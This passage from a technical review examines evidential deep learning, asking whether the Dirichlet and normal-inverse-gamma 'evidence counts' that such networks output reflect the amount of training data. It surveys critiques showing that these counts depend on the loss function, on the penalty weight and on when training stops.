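Sensoy and colleagues define evidence, eₖ, as "a measure of the amount of support collected from data" for a class. They compare detecting a pattern in the image to making an observation, which increases that class's parameter. But an eₖ of 9 does not mean that anyone observed nine labels for the image, or for images judged equivalent to it. Unlike a coin toss, which is a draw from the coin's θ, a pattern is not a draw from the image's class probabilities. Several patterns may also come from the same feature of the image, in which case they are not independent observations.

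Despite the name "Prior Network", the output Dirichlet has the role of a posterior. The prior is Dir(1, …, 1), and the evidence takes the place of the observed counts that Bayes' rule would add to it. Sensoy and colleagues themselves call their Dirichlet a prior when they derive one of the losses and a posterior when they compare their method with others. (Any posterior can serve as the prior for the next observation.)

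Liu and colleagues explicitly compare evidential networks with Bayes' rule, which adds 1 to a class's parameter after one label of that class. A generalized version of the rule adds an *evidence weight*, τ, which can be larger or smaller than 1. In their account, an evidential network replaces this addition with evidence that depends on the image, so the evidence acts as a set of pseudo-counts. This explains the form of the output, but it doesn't show that the network's numbers match any particular amount of data. If someone labeled one more copy of the image, Bayes' rule would add 1 to a single parameter, whereas retraining the network with that label could change all K parameters by any amount.

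Results from Chen and colleagues show how much the numbers depend on the training method. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the original loss and with their own simplified method, Re-EDL, which drops the variance term and makes the added 1 adjustable. They tried each with and without the penalty on misplaced evidence:

| Training method | Evidence for the correct class | Evidence on out-of-distribution images | Accuracy |
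|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with penalty | 283 | 29 | 88.5% |
| Original, without penalty | 1,123 | 471 | 90.2% |
| Re-EDL, with penalty | 70 | 10 | 90.1% |
| Re-EDL, without penalty | 830 | 302 | 90.1% |

The training data were the same in all four cases and the accuracy hardly changed, but the evidence for the correct class varied 16-fold. Evidence of about 300 was typical of familiar images under one method and of unfamiliar images under another. A user therefore can't tell from a single count whether the network was trained on much relevant data. Comparisons within one network can still be useful, since familiar images got more evidence than unfamiliar ones in every case. Without the penalty, both methods detected out-of-distribution images slightly better, even though they gave those images hundreds of pseudo-observations.

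### The dispute over the added 1

Adding 1 per class makes zero evidence correspond to the uniform Dirichlet, but this prior becomes very heavy when there are many classes. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a network with 100 classes outputs evidence of 100 for one class and none for the rest. That class's predicted probability is 101/200, or about a half, which they call "highly counter-intuitive". They replace the 1 with an adjustable λ, so that αₖ = eₖ + λ and the vacuity becomes Kλ/S. If we spread Jøsang's usual prior weight of 2 over the 100 classes, λ is 0.02, and the same evidence gives a probability of 0.98. De Campos and Benavoli, in *Inference with Multinomial Data*, had also argued for weakening a Dirichlet prior as the number of categories grows, because the usual priors can increase the squared error.

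A drawback of a small λ is that the Dirichlet for zero evidence is no longer uniform. Like the 1/K prior that Berger and colleagues recommend for large tables, it puts more weight on distributions in which a few classes hold most of the probability, even though the formula still gives a vacuity of 1.

Making λ adjustable also weakens the interpretation of evidence as a count. The predicted probabilities and the vacuity depend only on the ratio of the evidence to λ. For example, evidence of (40, 0, 0) with λ = 1 gives the same values as (4, 0, 0) with λ = 0.1. The Re-EDL loss is also the same for both, because it uses only the predicted probabilities. In the loss, λ therefore only sets the unit of evidence, much as the switchboard manager could choose between hours and minutes. λ still affects training, because the network's output function makes some amounts of evidence easier to reach than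 others.

Liu and colleagues let the prior weight change with the evidence. The weight starts at K, so that zero evidence still gives the uniform Dirichlet, and approaches a chosen constant as the evidence grows. This avoids the problem with 100 classes, but the prior is no longer fixed before the evidence arrives. If the constant is 2, the total count for 100 classes is 100 without evidence. One unit of evidence reduces it to about 4, whereas one real observation would raise it to 101.

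## How are virtual observations read from a regression network?

Many networks predict a number instead of a class, such as the distance to the object at one pixel of a photograph. In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) trained a network to output the parameters γ, ν, α and β of a normal-inverse-gamma distribution for each input. This distribution is the cook's conjugate prior for a bag's weight and her scale's noise. Amini and colleagues used γ as the prediction and treated ν and α as numbers of "virtual observations", another name for pseudo-observations.

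### Four outputs for each input

The network's γ can be any number. A function called softplus, log(1 + exp(x)), keeps the other three outputs positive, and the network adds 1 to α because the expected noise variance is finite only when α is above 1. The outputs then give a prediction and two variances:

- prediction: γ
- aleatoric variance, the expected variance of the noise: β/(α − 1)
- epistemic variance, the variance of the unknown mean: β/(ν(α − 1))

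The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν.

As with classifiers, the loss has to determine the counts indirectly. Its main term is the negative log of the density that the four outputs assign to the label. For a given noise variance σ², the label's variance is σ² from the noise plus σ²/ν from uncertainty about the mean. Averaging over the possible values of σ² gives a *Student's t-distribution*, which looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails. It has center γ, squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να) and 2α degrees of freedom, and it approaches a normal distribution as α grows.

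The rest of the loss is a penalty on evidence for wrong predictions. For a label y, it is

|y − γ| × (2ν + α)

multiplied by a small weight, which was 0.01 in the simplest test. Amini and colleagues call 2ν + α the "total evidence". Sensoy and colleagues had penalized misplaced evidence by its divergence from the uniform Dirichlet, but a normal-inverse-gamma prior with no evidence has ν = α = 0, and the divergence from it is undefined. Amini and colleagues also tried a prior with a tiny amount of evidence, but the results were extremely sensitive to the amount.

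In a reply to reviewers, they agreed that the penalty responds to evidence for the wrong value, not to a lack of evidence. They also agreed that nothing guarantees high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, but argued that their experiments supported it.

In those experiments, the method had the best log-likelihood, or statistically tied for it, on nine standard regression datasets. Each prediction took about 1 millisecond, compared with 3 to 4 for an ensemble of five networks and for dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Amini and colleagues also trained networks on over 27,000 indoor photographs to estimate the depth of each pixel. They then checked whether, for example, 90% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time. The method's average calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout.

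### A slip in the total

Meinert and Lavin (2021) pointed out in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* that the total evidence should be ν + 2α, because each real reading raises both ν and 2α by 1. Ten readings raise this total by 20 but raise 2ν + α by 25.

Changing the penalty's weight can't correct the error, because it scales both terms equally. Relative to α, the original penalty pushes ν down four times as hard as the corrected one would.

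The original formula is still in use. *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression* (2026) calls ν "the pseudo-observation count" and penalizes 2ν + α. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, a particle-physics paper by Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025), contains a related slip. It describes the variance as coming from α observations with a sum of squared deviations of 2ν, but the updating rules give 2α observations and a sum of 2β.

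### Different counts, same prediction

Correcting the sum leaves a larger problem. A Student's t-distribution has only three parameters, while the network has four outputs. The likelihood depends on ν and β only through the combination β(1 + ν)/ν, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. For example, all the rows below have α = 2 and a squared scale of 9:

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance |
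|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 16.4 | 18 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 9 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 1.8 | 18 |

The three rows assign the same density to every possible label, so no number of labels could distinguish them. Yet the share of variance attributed to ignorance is 91% in the first row and only 10% in the last.

The cook would have the same difficulty with a single surprising reading, which might come from a noisy scale or a poor guess at the bag's weight. A second reading of the same bag would help, because a poor guess would tend to differ from both readings in the same direction, while the scale's noise varies from one reading to the next. The loss scores each label separately, so it doesn't use such pairs.

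The penalty does differ between the rows, but it is always lowest for the smallest ν. With an error of 3 and a weight of 0.01, it is 0.066 for the first row, 0.12 for the second and 0.60 for the third. As Meinert and Lavin point out, the network could keep lowering its loss by moving ν toward zero and adjusting β to match. In that limit, it would attribute all the variance to ignorance, however much data it had. In practice, the limit is numerically unstable and training doesn't reach it. A penalty that used ν + 2α would also be lowest for the smallest ν.

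The penalty also depends on the units of the labels. If the cook switched from grams to kilograms, every error would be 1,000 times smaller, and so would the penalty, while the likelihood part of the loss would change only by a constant. The penalty would therefore push ν down much less strongly during training. Amini and colleagues standardized the labels in their benchmark tests, which avoids this problem, but the loss still favors a small ν.

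### What ν measured in a simple test

If the loss doesn't determine ν, the method's sensible results need explaining. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, looked for the reason in one of the original experiments. They generated 1,000 points with x spread evenly between −4 and 4 and y equal to x³ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 3. They then trained 50 networks from different random starting points.

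The networks reproduced the original finding that epistemic uncertainty is large outside the range of the training data. But the individual outputs didn't match their supposed meanings. α settled near 2, although one would expect a large value with normal noise and dense data. The aleatoric standard deviation peaked at roughly 0.7, although the true noise was 3 everywhere. The scale of the t-distribution came out close to 3, so the networks learned the correct overall spread.

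With α = 2 and a scale of 3, an aleatoric standard deviation of 0.7 implies that ν is about 0.03. Read as a count, that is about a thirtieth of an observation, in a region with about 125 training points per unit of x.

Meinert and colleagues found that ν mostly reflected how quickly the prediction converged at each point. The penalty lowers ν at a rate proportional to the current error, so ν falls further where the network takes longer to fit the curve. The errors in the first few passes through the data had the most influence on the final ν. For example, a network that starts by predicting values near zero is off by about 64 at x = 4 but only by about 1 at x = 1.

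A second mechanism keeps ν from collapsing. When Meinert and colleagues added a similar penalty to other loss functions, ν quickly fell to zero within numerical precision. In evidential regression, ν also affects the width of the t-distribution, together with α and β. Early in training, the distribution has to be wide to cover the network's large errors, and a smaller ν helps to widen it. Once the errors shrink, the distribution has to narrow, which works against further reductions in ν. ν can drift down while β compensates only when the width is about right, and by then the errors are small and the penalty is weak.

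So ν is somewhat related to the data. A region with many examples contributes more to each pass through the training set, so the network will often fit it sooner. Meinert and colleagues suggest that the history of convergence could provide useful information about uncertainty. But the speed of fitting also depends on the shape of the curve, the starting point and the optimizer, none of which measures how much evidence there is.

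### New definitions of the two uncertainties

Meinert and colleagues proposed using the scale of the t-distribution as the aleatoric uncertainty, since that was the quantity that had matched the true noise:

√(β(1 + ν)/(αν))

They proposed 1/√ν, the ratio of the two original standard deviations, as the epistemic uncertainty. In the table above, the aleatoric uncertainty is then 3 in every row, and the epistemic uncertainty is 3.2, 1 and 0.33. The epistemic uncertainty now has no units and is meant only for comparing inputs. The redefinition separates what the likelihood can determine from what it can't, but the value of ν still comes from the penalty and the course of training.

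Meinert and colleagues also suggested dividing the error in the penalty by the scale of the t-distribution, so that noise in the labels would not by itself reduce ν. This change also removes the penalty's dependence on units, and *DeepUQ* (2024) adopted it. They tested a version of the new loss, with a normal distribution in place of the t-distribution, on generated data with a narrow spike that the network could not fit. The noise was ten times larger on one side of the spike than on the other. The epistemic uncertainty around the spike was lopsided with the original loss and roughly symmetric with the new one.

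On the depth-estimation task, however, 1/√ν was less useful than the original epistemic uncertainty. The original measure was nearly the same as the scale of the t-distribution, which would normally describe noise. Meinert and colleagues then trained a network with an ordinary normal likelihood and no pseudo-counts. Its predicted standard deviation was well calibrated after 26,000 training steps. After 45,000 steps it was less well calibrated but better at separating indoor scenes from unfamiliar outdoor ones. Much of the method's success on this task may therefore come from learning a good overall spread, which doesn't require evidence counts.

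They concluded that evidential regression is a heuristic and that only relative changes in its epistemic uncertainty are meaningful. They still considered it valuable when high uncertainty only means that a person takes over the case. That use depends more on how the inputs rank by uncertainty than on the exact values. The method also needs neither repeated runs nor examples of unfamiliar inputs.

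### Tying the two counts together

Meinert and Lavin had earlier proposed a more direct repair, which fixes the ratio between the two counts by setting 2α = rν for a constant r. They argued that the mean and the variance should not come from very different numbers of virtual observations. With the ratio fixed, the network has three free outputs, as many as the t-distribution has parameters, and no longer needs the penalty.

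The value of r is still a choice. With α = 2 and a squared scale of 9, r = 1 gives ν = 4 and an epistemic variance of 3.6, while r = 2 gives ν = 2 and an epistemic variance of 6. Meinert and Lavin acknowledged that the overall scale of the two uncertainties is lost and that users who need it must rescale the results. The data now determine ν only through α, which describes how heavy the tails are. Estimating α takes a large sample, because few labels fall in the tails. Frequent outliers would also keep ν low, even with a great many labels.

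Bahl and colleagues compared the tied version (with r = 1) with the original penalty in networks trained to replace slow calculations of amplitudes, which determine how likely a given outcome of a particle collision is. Both versions had a typical relative error of about 0.003% and well-calibrated aleatoric uncertainty. In both, the epistemic uncertainty was much smaller than the aleatoric, and too small for the networks' actual errors. When the researchers added noise to a narrow range of the training data, the penalty version gave "significantly worse results". The tied version recovered the shape of the noisy region when the noise was 1% or 10%, but blurred its edges at 0.1%.

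An epistemic uncertainty well below the aleatoric means that ν was well above 1. On the cubic curve, ν was far below 1 with the same penalty and the same weight of 0.01. The two tasks differ in many ways, but the ν of 0.03 on the cubic curve and the large ν here can't be compared as amounts of evidence.

### Choosing the count with a prior

Another way to determine ν is to replace the penalty with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a complete normal-inverse-gamma prior. Wang (2026), in *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder*, proved that this gives exactly one ν for each setting of the other quantities. The proof is for a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few hidden variables and reconstructs the input from them. Each hidden variable has the same four parameters, and the reconstruction again depends on only three combinations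 of them.

The selected ν can behave strangely as a count because it can increase without any extra data. Suppose the prior has ν = 1, α = 2 and β = 9, and the network's distribution has α = 2 and a squared scale of 9. Wang's formula gives ν = 1 if γ equals the prior mean, 3.8 if γ is 6 units away, and about 15 if it is 12 units away. The divergence includes the squared distance from the prior mean, divided by the noise variance. A larger distance therefore favors a larger β, and ν must rise with β to keep the scale the same. Wang concludes that ν carries no information beyond the prior and the three quantities that the reconstruction determines.

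*ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing CT scans, proposes an approach closer to the original meaning of the counts. The network would predict the size n, the average and the scatter of an imaginary local dataset, and the exact conjugate update would combine them with a fixed prior. Both ν and 2α would then grow by n, as they do with real readings. This rules out parameter combinations that no single dataset could produce from that prior. But if the network learns n from the same likelihood, n again depends on the tails, because α is the prior's α plus n/2.

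### Repairs to the training

Other changes aim to improve training without addressing what the counts mean. Oh and Shin (2022), in *Improving Evidential Deep Learning via Multi-task Learning*, proved that the likelihood stops correcting γ as ν approaches zero with the other outputs fixed, because the predicted distribution becomes so wide that even a large error barely affects the likelihood. They added a squared-error term, limited so that it wouldn't interfere with the uncertainty estimates, and the predictions became more accurate.

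*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (Ye et al., 2024) addresses a similar problem that occurs when α is close to 1, where the softplus function is nearly flat and α barely changes. It adds a term that raises α at a rate proportional to the prediction error. This lets the network resume learning, but larger errors then add virtual observations faster, which is the opposite of what the original penalty was meant to do.

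According to *EviDep* (2026), Wu and colleagues introduced a different penalty in 2024 to counter a contraction of the evidence. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) uses another, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. These penalties may improve the uncertainty estimates, but each one also changes the number of virtual observations that a network outputs for the same data.

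### Recent defenses

Recent defenses of the method mostly rest on its usefulness. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates how relevant search results are from users' clicks, accepts that minimizing the loss does not give the predicted distributions the right shape. It still uses evidential learning as a heuristic, adding a term that favors spread-out distributions and stopping training early. The early stopping is consistent with Meinert and colleagues' finding that ν depends on when training ends. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review of methods for physics, is more favorable and reports that evidential regression and ensembles can be similarly well calibrated in practice.

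In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), the standard evidential network's 90% intervals contained the true value only 41% to 81% of the time on the datasets with smoothly varying properties. *ConfEviSurrogate* (2025) combines evidential regression with conformal prediction, which uses held-out labeled examples to adjust the width of the intervals. This adjustment can bring coverage close to 90% on similar data even if ν is wrong, because it uses only the true labels and the predicted intervals.

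## Do the predicted counts grow with the data?

A statistician who starts with a total count of S₀ and then sees n labels for the same input ends with a total of S = S₀ + n, so the vacuity, K/S, falls toward zero as n grows. If a network's counts represent data, training it on a larger dataset of the same kind should raise them too.

The comparison takes some care because a training set rarely contains the same image twice. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, note that learning methods get around this by also using the labels of nearby inputs. A decision tree, for example, assumes that the class probabilities are constant within a region, so each region is like one coin tossed many times. Bengs et al. use the coin to set two requirements for a second-order distribution learned from data. First, its uncertainty,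 averaged over the data sets that might occur, should never rise as the number of tosses grows, and should eventually fall. This can hold only on average, because a single surprising toss can widen even an exact posterior. Second, with unlimited tosses, the distribution should shrink to a single point at the true θ.

Evidential training minimizes the average loss per example, which suggests that the predicted counts won't grow with the data. Any Beta distribution has the same average loss on 3 heads in 10 tosses as on 300 heads in 1,000. The same Beta is therefore best for both data sets, although the second is a hundred times larger. Which Beta is best depends on the loss function.

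### Scoring the average prediction

The simplest loss is the negative log of αₖ/S, the average probability that the Dirichlet gives to the observed class. For a coin that lands heads three times in ten, Beta(3, 7), Beta(30, 70) and Beta(300, 700) all have the lowest possible loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two parameters and not on their sum, S.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues prove this in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) for Dirichlet distributions and for the normal-inverse-gamma distributions of evidential regression, where ν was free in the same way. They also trained 40 networks from different random starting points on the same 1,000 examples, and a and b varied widely between networks.

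Count data are different. Suppose the switchboard manager trains a network to output a gamma distribution for the rate of calls. Averaging the Poisson distribution over Gamma(k, t) gives a negative binomial distribution with mean k/t and variance (k/t)(1 + 1/t), so the data do determine k and t. But if the hourly totals follow such a distribution with a mean of 3 and a variance of 4.5, any long record leads to Gamma(6, 2). The "two hours" reflect how much the calls vary from hour to hour, not how many hours she recorded.

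A penalty on the divergence from a uniform prior removes the freedom in S, but it doesn't make S depend on the amount of data. For a fair coin, Beta(1, 1) already makes the right prediction and incurs no penalty, so it remains the best output after a million tosses, even though it represents zero evidence.

### Averaging the loss over the distribution

Many evidential classifiers, including the original one, average the loss over class probabilities drawn from the predicted Dirichlet. For the log loss and a coin with 30% heads, this gives:

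| Output | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| Beta(3, 7) | 0.6640 |
| Beta(30, 70) | 0.6159 |
| Beta(300, 700) | 0.6114 |
| All probability at θ = 0.3 | 0.6109 |

The loss always falls as the distribution narrows around its mean. This is because −log θ curves upward, so its average over a spread of values is higher than its value at the mean. The squared error of Sensoy and colleagues behaves the same way. Bengs and colleagues prove that the best output is a single point at the observed proportion, however many tosses there were. After one toss that lands heads, the best output is complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

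Jürgens and colleagues extend the result to networks flexible enough to fit any such output. In their experiments, a and b were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

Scoring all the tosses together doesn't help either. The loss in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* uses the probability of the whole record of clicks, averaged over the predicted distributions. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the best distribution puts all its probability on the parameters that make the record most probable. For three heads in ten tosses, in a given order, Beta(3, 7) gives a probability of 0.0015, while putting all the probability on 0.3 gives 0.0022. A Bayesian avoids this collapse to a point by choosing her prior before seeing the tosses.

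### Adding a penalty

Most evidential methods prevent the collapse with a penalty, commonly λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's Dirichlet from a prior. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) derived the exact result of training with this penalty and the log loss.

Let Q be the network's distribution for an input x, and let p(k|x) be the true probability of class k. The expected loss is

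average under Q of [−Σ p(k|x) log θₖ] + λ × average under Q of log(Q/prior)

Dividing by λ doesn't move the minimum. With τ = 1/λ, the evidence weight, the two averages combine into one:

average under Q of log(Q / [prior × Π θₖ^(τ·p(k|x))])

Apart from a constant, this is the divergence of Q from the distribution proportional to the expression in square brackets. It is smallest when the two are the same. Multiplying a Dirichlet density by a power of θₖ adds that power to αₖ, so the best output is a Dirichlet with

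αₖ = prior parameter of class k + τ·p(k|x)

Its total count is S₀ + τ. Bayes' rule adds n times the observed proportion of each class, and here τ has taken the place of n. The table compares the two for ten classes and the prior Dir(1, …, 1):

| Labels for the input | Vacuity by Bayes' rule | Vacuity with τ = 10 | Vacuity with τ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
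| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

The last column corresponds to λ = 0.0001, the default in the experiments of Shen and colleagues.

The total doesn't show whether the network has learned anything. If the ten classes are equally common and τ is 10, a network that ignores its input does best by giving each class one unit of evidence, while one that recognizes every image does best by giving ten units to the correct class. Both networks have a total count of 20.

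The choice of τ also affects the aleatoric uncertainty, which should depend only on the coin. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the variance of a toss is 0.09. With τ = 10, the best output is Beta(10, 2), which gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.128. Shen and colleagues found the same dependence on λ in trained networks.

### One prior for every example

The count stays fixed because the training objective applies the penalty to every example, so the prior's influence doesn't fade as the data accumulate. Bengs and colleagues describe this as "one prior per training instance". If the objective summed the losses of all n labels and applied the penalty once, the best output would add τ pseudo-counts for every label, which is exactly Bayes' rule when λ = 1.

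Their simulation seems to illustrate this by accident. They used the squared error to compute the best distribution for up to 100,000 coin tosses, then measured its entropy in bits after dividing the range of θ into 1,000 bins. For a fair coin and λ = 10, the entropy was 8.19 with 1,000 tosses, 6.53 with 10,000 and 4.87 with 100,000. An exact posterior would show the same drop of 1.66 bits for each tenfold increase, because its width shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, N. The entropy also depends almost entirely on N/λ, so 100 tosses with λ = 1 also give 8.19. These numbers are consistent with a penalty applied once to the whole data set, although the loss defined in the paper applies it to every toss.

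One could make λ smaller as the training set grows. Bengs and colleagues object that someone outside the learning process would then be setting the uncertainty. Every image would also get the same increase in its predicted count, whether or not the new training images resembled it.

They had also argued that a small λ makes the distribution collapse to a point, while a large one stops it from converging to the truth. Shen and colleagues found that the proofs wrongly set the differential entropy of a single point to zero instead of minus infinity. In the corrected analysis, no positive λ makes the distribution collapse, but for any fixed λ it keeps some width no matter how much data there is.

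### Which methods the formula covers

The formula applies to several methods that their inventors justified in different ways. Shen and colleagues show that the losses of belief matching and Posterior Networks are equivalent to it. The loss on familiar inputs in a later version of Prior Networks, which reverses the order of the two distributions in the divergence, is also equivalent. The original Prior Network instead fits a mixture of Dirichlets with preset total counts.

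The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues has no such closed form. With the penalty above and a uniform prior, the ideal distribution for a coin is a normal curve centered on the true θ and cut off at 0 and 1. Its width depends only on λ. The network's Beta distribution can only approximate this curve.

The analysis also simplifies the original penalty, which does not apply to evidence for the correct class. With the original penalty, the loss on an image whose label is certain keeps falling as that evidence grows. No finite amount of evidence minimizes the loss, so the count depends on when training stops.

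### What a single label can't reveal

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any other loss could do better. Suitable losses, such as log loss, exist for ordinary probabilities. Someone who believes that heads has a probability of 0.3 minimizes her expected log loss only by reporting 0.3. Statisticians call a loss with this property *strictly proper*. A strictly proper second-order loss would have to make Beta(3, 7) the only best report for someone whose belief is Beta(3, 7), and likewise for Beta(300, 700).

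No loss based on the next toss can do this. Both people give heads a probability of 0.3, so they expect the same loss from any report, and the same report is best for both.

The paper's theorem is stronger than the simpler argument. Under certain conditions, according to the theorem, the honest report can't even be one of several best reports. This is too strong, because the squared error of the average prediction meets one set of those conditions for two classes, and the honest report minimizes that loss, as does every other report with the same mean. The simpler argument is enough to show why labels alone can't teach a network the right S.

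Bengs and colleagues suggest that a meaningful loss would need observed class probabilities instead of labels. But each input has only one fixed set of class probabilities, so they can't be drawn repeatedly. They conclude that learning at this level has to be Bayesian and start from a prior.

Shen and colleagues reply that the result covers only losses that compare the output with labels. A network can instead learn to reproduce a second-order distribution that researchers have already constructed another way, for example from many networks trained on different samples of the data.

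### Tests with more data

Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential networks with a direct measure of how much predictions depend on the training sample. They generated inputs x between 0 and 0.5 with binary labels, whose probability of being positive varied smoothly between 0.5 and 0.9. For each sample size, they drew 100 training sets and trained an ordinary classifier on each. They called the spread of the 100 predictions at a given x the *reference distribution*.

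They used samples of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. When they averaged the log loss over the predicted Beta without a penalty, the evidential network's distribution was close to a single point at all three sizes. An entropy penalty with λ = 0.01 made it wider, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially for x above 0.5, where there were no training data. By the formula above, the best total count at any training input is 102 for all three sample sizes. Where the true probability is 0.5, this gives a 95% interval from about 0.40 to 0.60.

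Values of λ from 0 to 0.5 gave no clear improvement. Jürgens and colleagues explain that the penalty sets an "uncertainty budget" for the whole training set. Their theorem proves only that some values of λ give the wrong distribution, so a well-chosen λ might still work for a particular problem. But the reference distribution narrows as the sample grows, so a single λ is unlikely to suit every sample size.

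Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on real data, training several types of evidential classifier on increasingly large datasets. Accuracy on held-out examples rose, but the average epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, hardly changed.

### Why unfamiliar inputs can still stand out

A count can be useless as a measure of sample size and still help to detect out-of-distribution inputs. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, a belief-matching network trained on CIFAR-10 gave the following detection scores. The second column shows the same method trained on CIFAR-100:

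| Unfamiliar images | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 97.5% | 71.5% |
| Clothing | 93.6% | 74.6% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 87.4% | 71.4% |

They explain the successes by comparing evidential networks with an earlier type of detector, whose "energy" score corresponds to −log S in an evidential network. Training lowers the earlier detector's energy on familiar inputs and raises it on examples of unfamiliar ones. An evidential loss likewise pushes S toward a large value on the training images, and some methods also push it toward K on unfamiliar examples. These two targets can separate familiar from unfamiliar images without making S a measure of how much data the network has seen.

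Two further experiments support this account. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.0001, which raises τ from 10 to 10,000, consistently improved detection on CIFAR-10. Detection was also about as good when the usual objective was replaced with a simple squared error that pulls the log of each αₖ toward a preset target. The Bayesian derivation of the loss therefore seems to contribute little to detection.

The account is less complete for methods like belief matching, which train without unfamiliar examples. Their loss doesn't specify S away from the training data, so detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on how the network extrapolates. When Shen and colleagues trained a belief-matching network on three clusters of points in a plane, it failed to distinguish the clusters from the empty regions around them.

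Jürgens and colleagues point out in the method's favor that detecting unfamiliar inputs, or choosing which examples to label next, requires only a ranking. They suggest that the scores might reflect how densely the training data cover different regions of the network's internal features, but say that this needs more research. However, a ranking can't show when there are enough labels, because the counts don't necessarily rise as people add labels. And if someone retrains the network with a different λ, a rule such as "ask a person when vacuity exceeds 0.5" may need a new threshold.

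### A posterior after one weighted label

To defend evidential learning, Liu and colleagues use *tempered* updating, a generalized Bayes' rule in which one label adds τ to the parameter of its class. They show that minimizing the divergence from the tempered posterior leads to the log loss with a penalty of weight λ = 1/τ.

This makes the mathematics coherent, but the posterior is what you would get by seeing one label and counting it τ times. With ten classes and τ = 1, the vacuity stays at 0.91 however large the training set is.

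They accept that the uncertainty doesn't vanish with more data, but argue that it isn't epistemic uncertainty in the full sense. They reserve that term for uncertainty about the network's own parameters, which evidential methods leave out because they train a single network. The Dirichlet then represents *distributional uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the class probabilities once the network's parameters are fixed. This distinction is reasonable, but under it a large count no longer means a lot of data.

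In their experiments on corrupted photographs, vacuity rose together with the Dirichlet's mutual information and variance, while disagreement among an ensemble of networks followed a different pattern. It is weak evidence that the first three rose together, because they all come from the same Dirichlet and are roughly proportional to 1/S. The ensemble's different pattern is more informative, since it suggests that the two approaches measure different things.

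Their own method changes τ during training. After each pass through the data, they set τ to a constant divided by a running sum of the network's average total counts. This sum depends on the number of passes and on the network's own outputs, so it doesn't count training examples, although they describe the method as controlling the effective sample size. Results were mixed when they measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, using vacuity as the score. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, their method scored 92.6% at detecting house numbers, compared with 85.0% for the relaxed method of Chen and colleagues. At detecting CIFAR-100 photographs, their method scored 85.4% and the relaxed method 87.7%.

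### Is resampling the right standard?

The fixed total of S₀ + τ follows from the loss and doesn't depend on any standard for how uncertain a network should be. But one needs such a standard to measure how much too certain or too uncertain a network is. Jürgens and colleagues don't claim that their reference distribution is the true epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the type of network, the loss and the optimizer. Researchers can also draw new training sets freely only when they know the process that generates the data, which in practice means simulations.

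Another difficulty is that the reference distribution describes how much the estimate would vary over repeated samples, which can be much less than the uncertainty of someone who has seen only one sample. If a coin has two heads, every set of three tosses gives three heads, so the observed proportion is always 1 and the reference distribution is a single point. Someone who has seen only one such set can't know this, and by the rule of succession she would still give tails a probability of 1/5.

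*Position* (2025) argues that methods that measure only variation have the opposite problem, because they leave out bias. If every network is too simple to follow a curve, they may all make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like certainty. The paper also divides the variation into parts due to the training data and to the training procedure, such as the random starting point. An ensemble of networks trained on a single data set captures only the second part, so it isn't a complete standard for evidential networks either.

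*Can we trust our models?* proposes another standard, *epistemic calibration*, which averages over inputs with the same prediction instead of checking against the true probability at each input. It argues that a second-order model that passes this test can be trusted locally, even if nobody can estimate epistemic uncertainty as a whole. But it proves that such a model's spread can't include the bias.

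## Can the counts be tied to the training data?

An evidential classifier's loss leads to a total count that depends on the evidence weight τ, not on the number of training examples. Several newer methods therefore calculate the count from the training data. An input gets a high count if many training examples lie near it, and a count close to zero if none do. The size of the count depends on how "near" is defined.

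### A budget of pseudo-observations

In a direct evidential network, nothing limits the counts for inputs that differ from the training data. In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) pointed out that the pseudo-observations summed over all possible inputs can greatly outnumber the real observations. Their method fixes the total count at the number of training examples and distributes it over the possible inputs.

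An *encoder* network first turns each input into a short list of numbers z, its *representation*. For each class k, a *normalizing flow* then estimates the probability density p(z|k) of the representations. (A flow starts from a simple distribution, such as a normal, and bends it in a series of reversible steps until it fits the data.) If Nₖ training examples belong to class k, its concentration parameter is

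αₖ = 1 + Nₖ · p(z|k)

For example, if two classes have 5,000 training examples each and their densities at z are 0.002 and 0.0002, the output is Beta(11, 2).

A density integrates to 1, so the pseudo-observations of class k integrate to Nₖ over the space of representations. A flow that puts high density where the training examples lie must put low density elsewhere. The output therefore approaches the uniform prior far from the data, without the network needing to train on unfamiliar examples.

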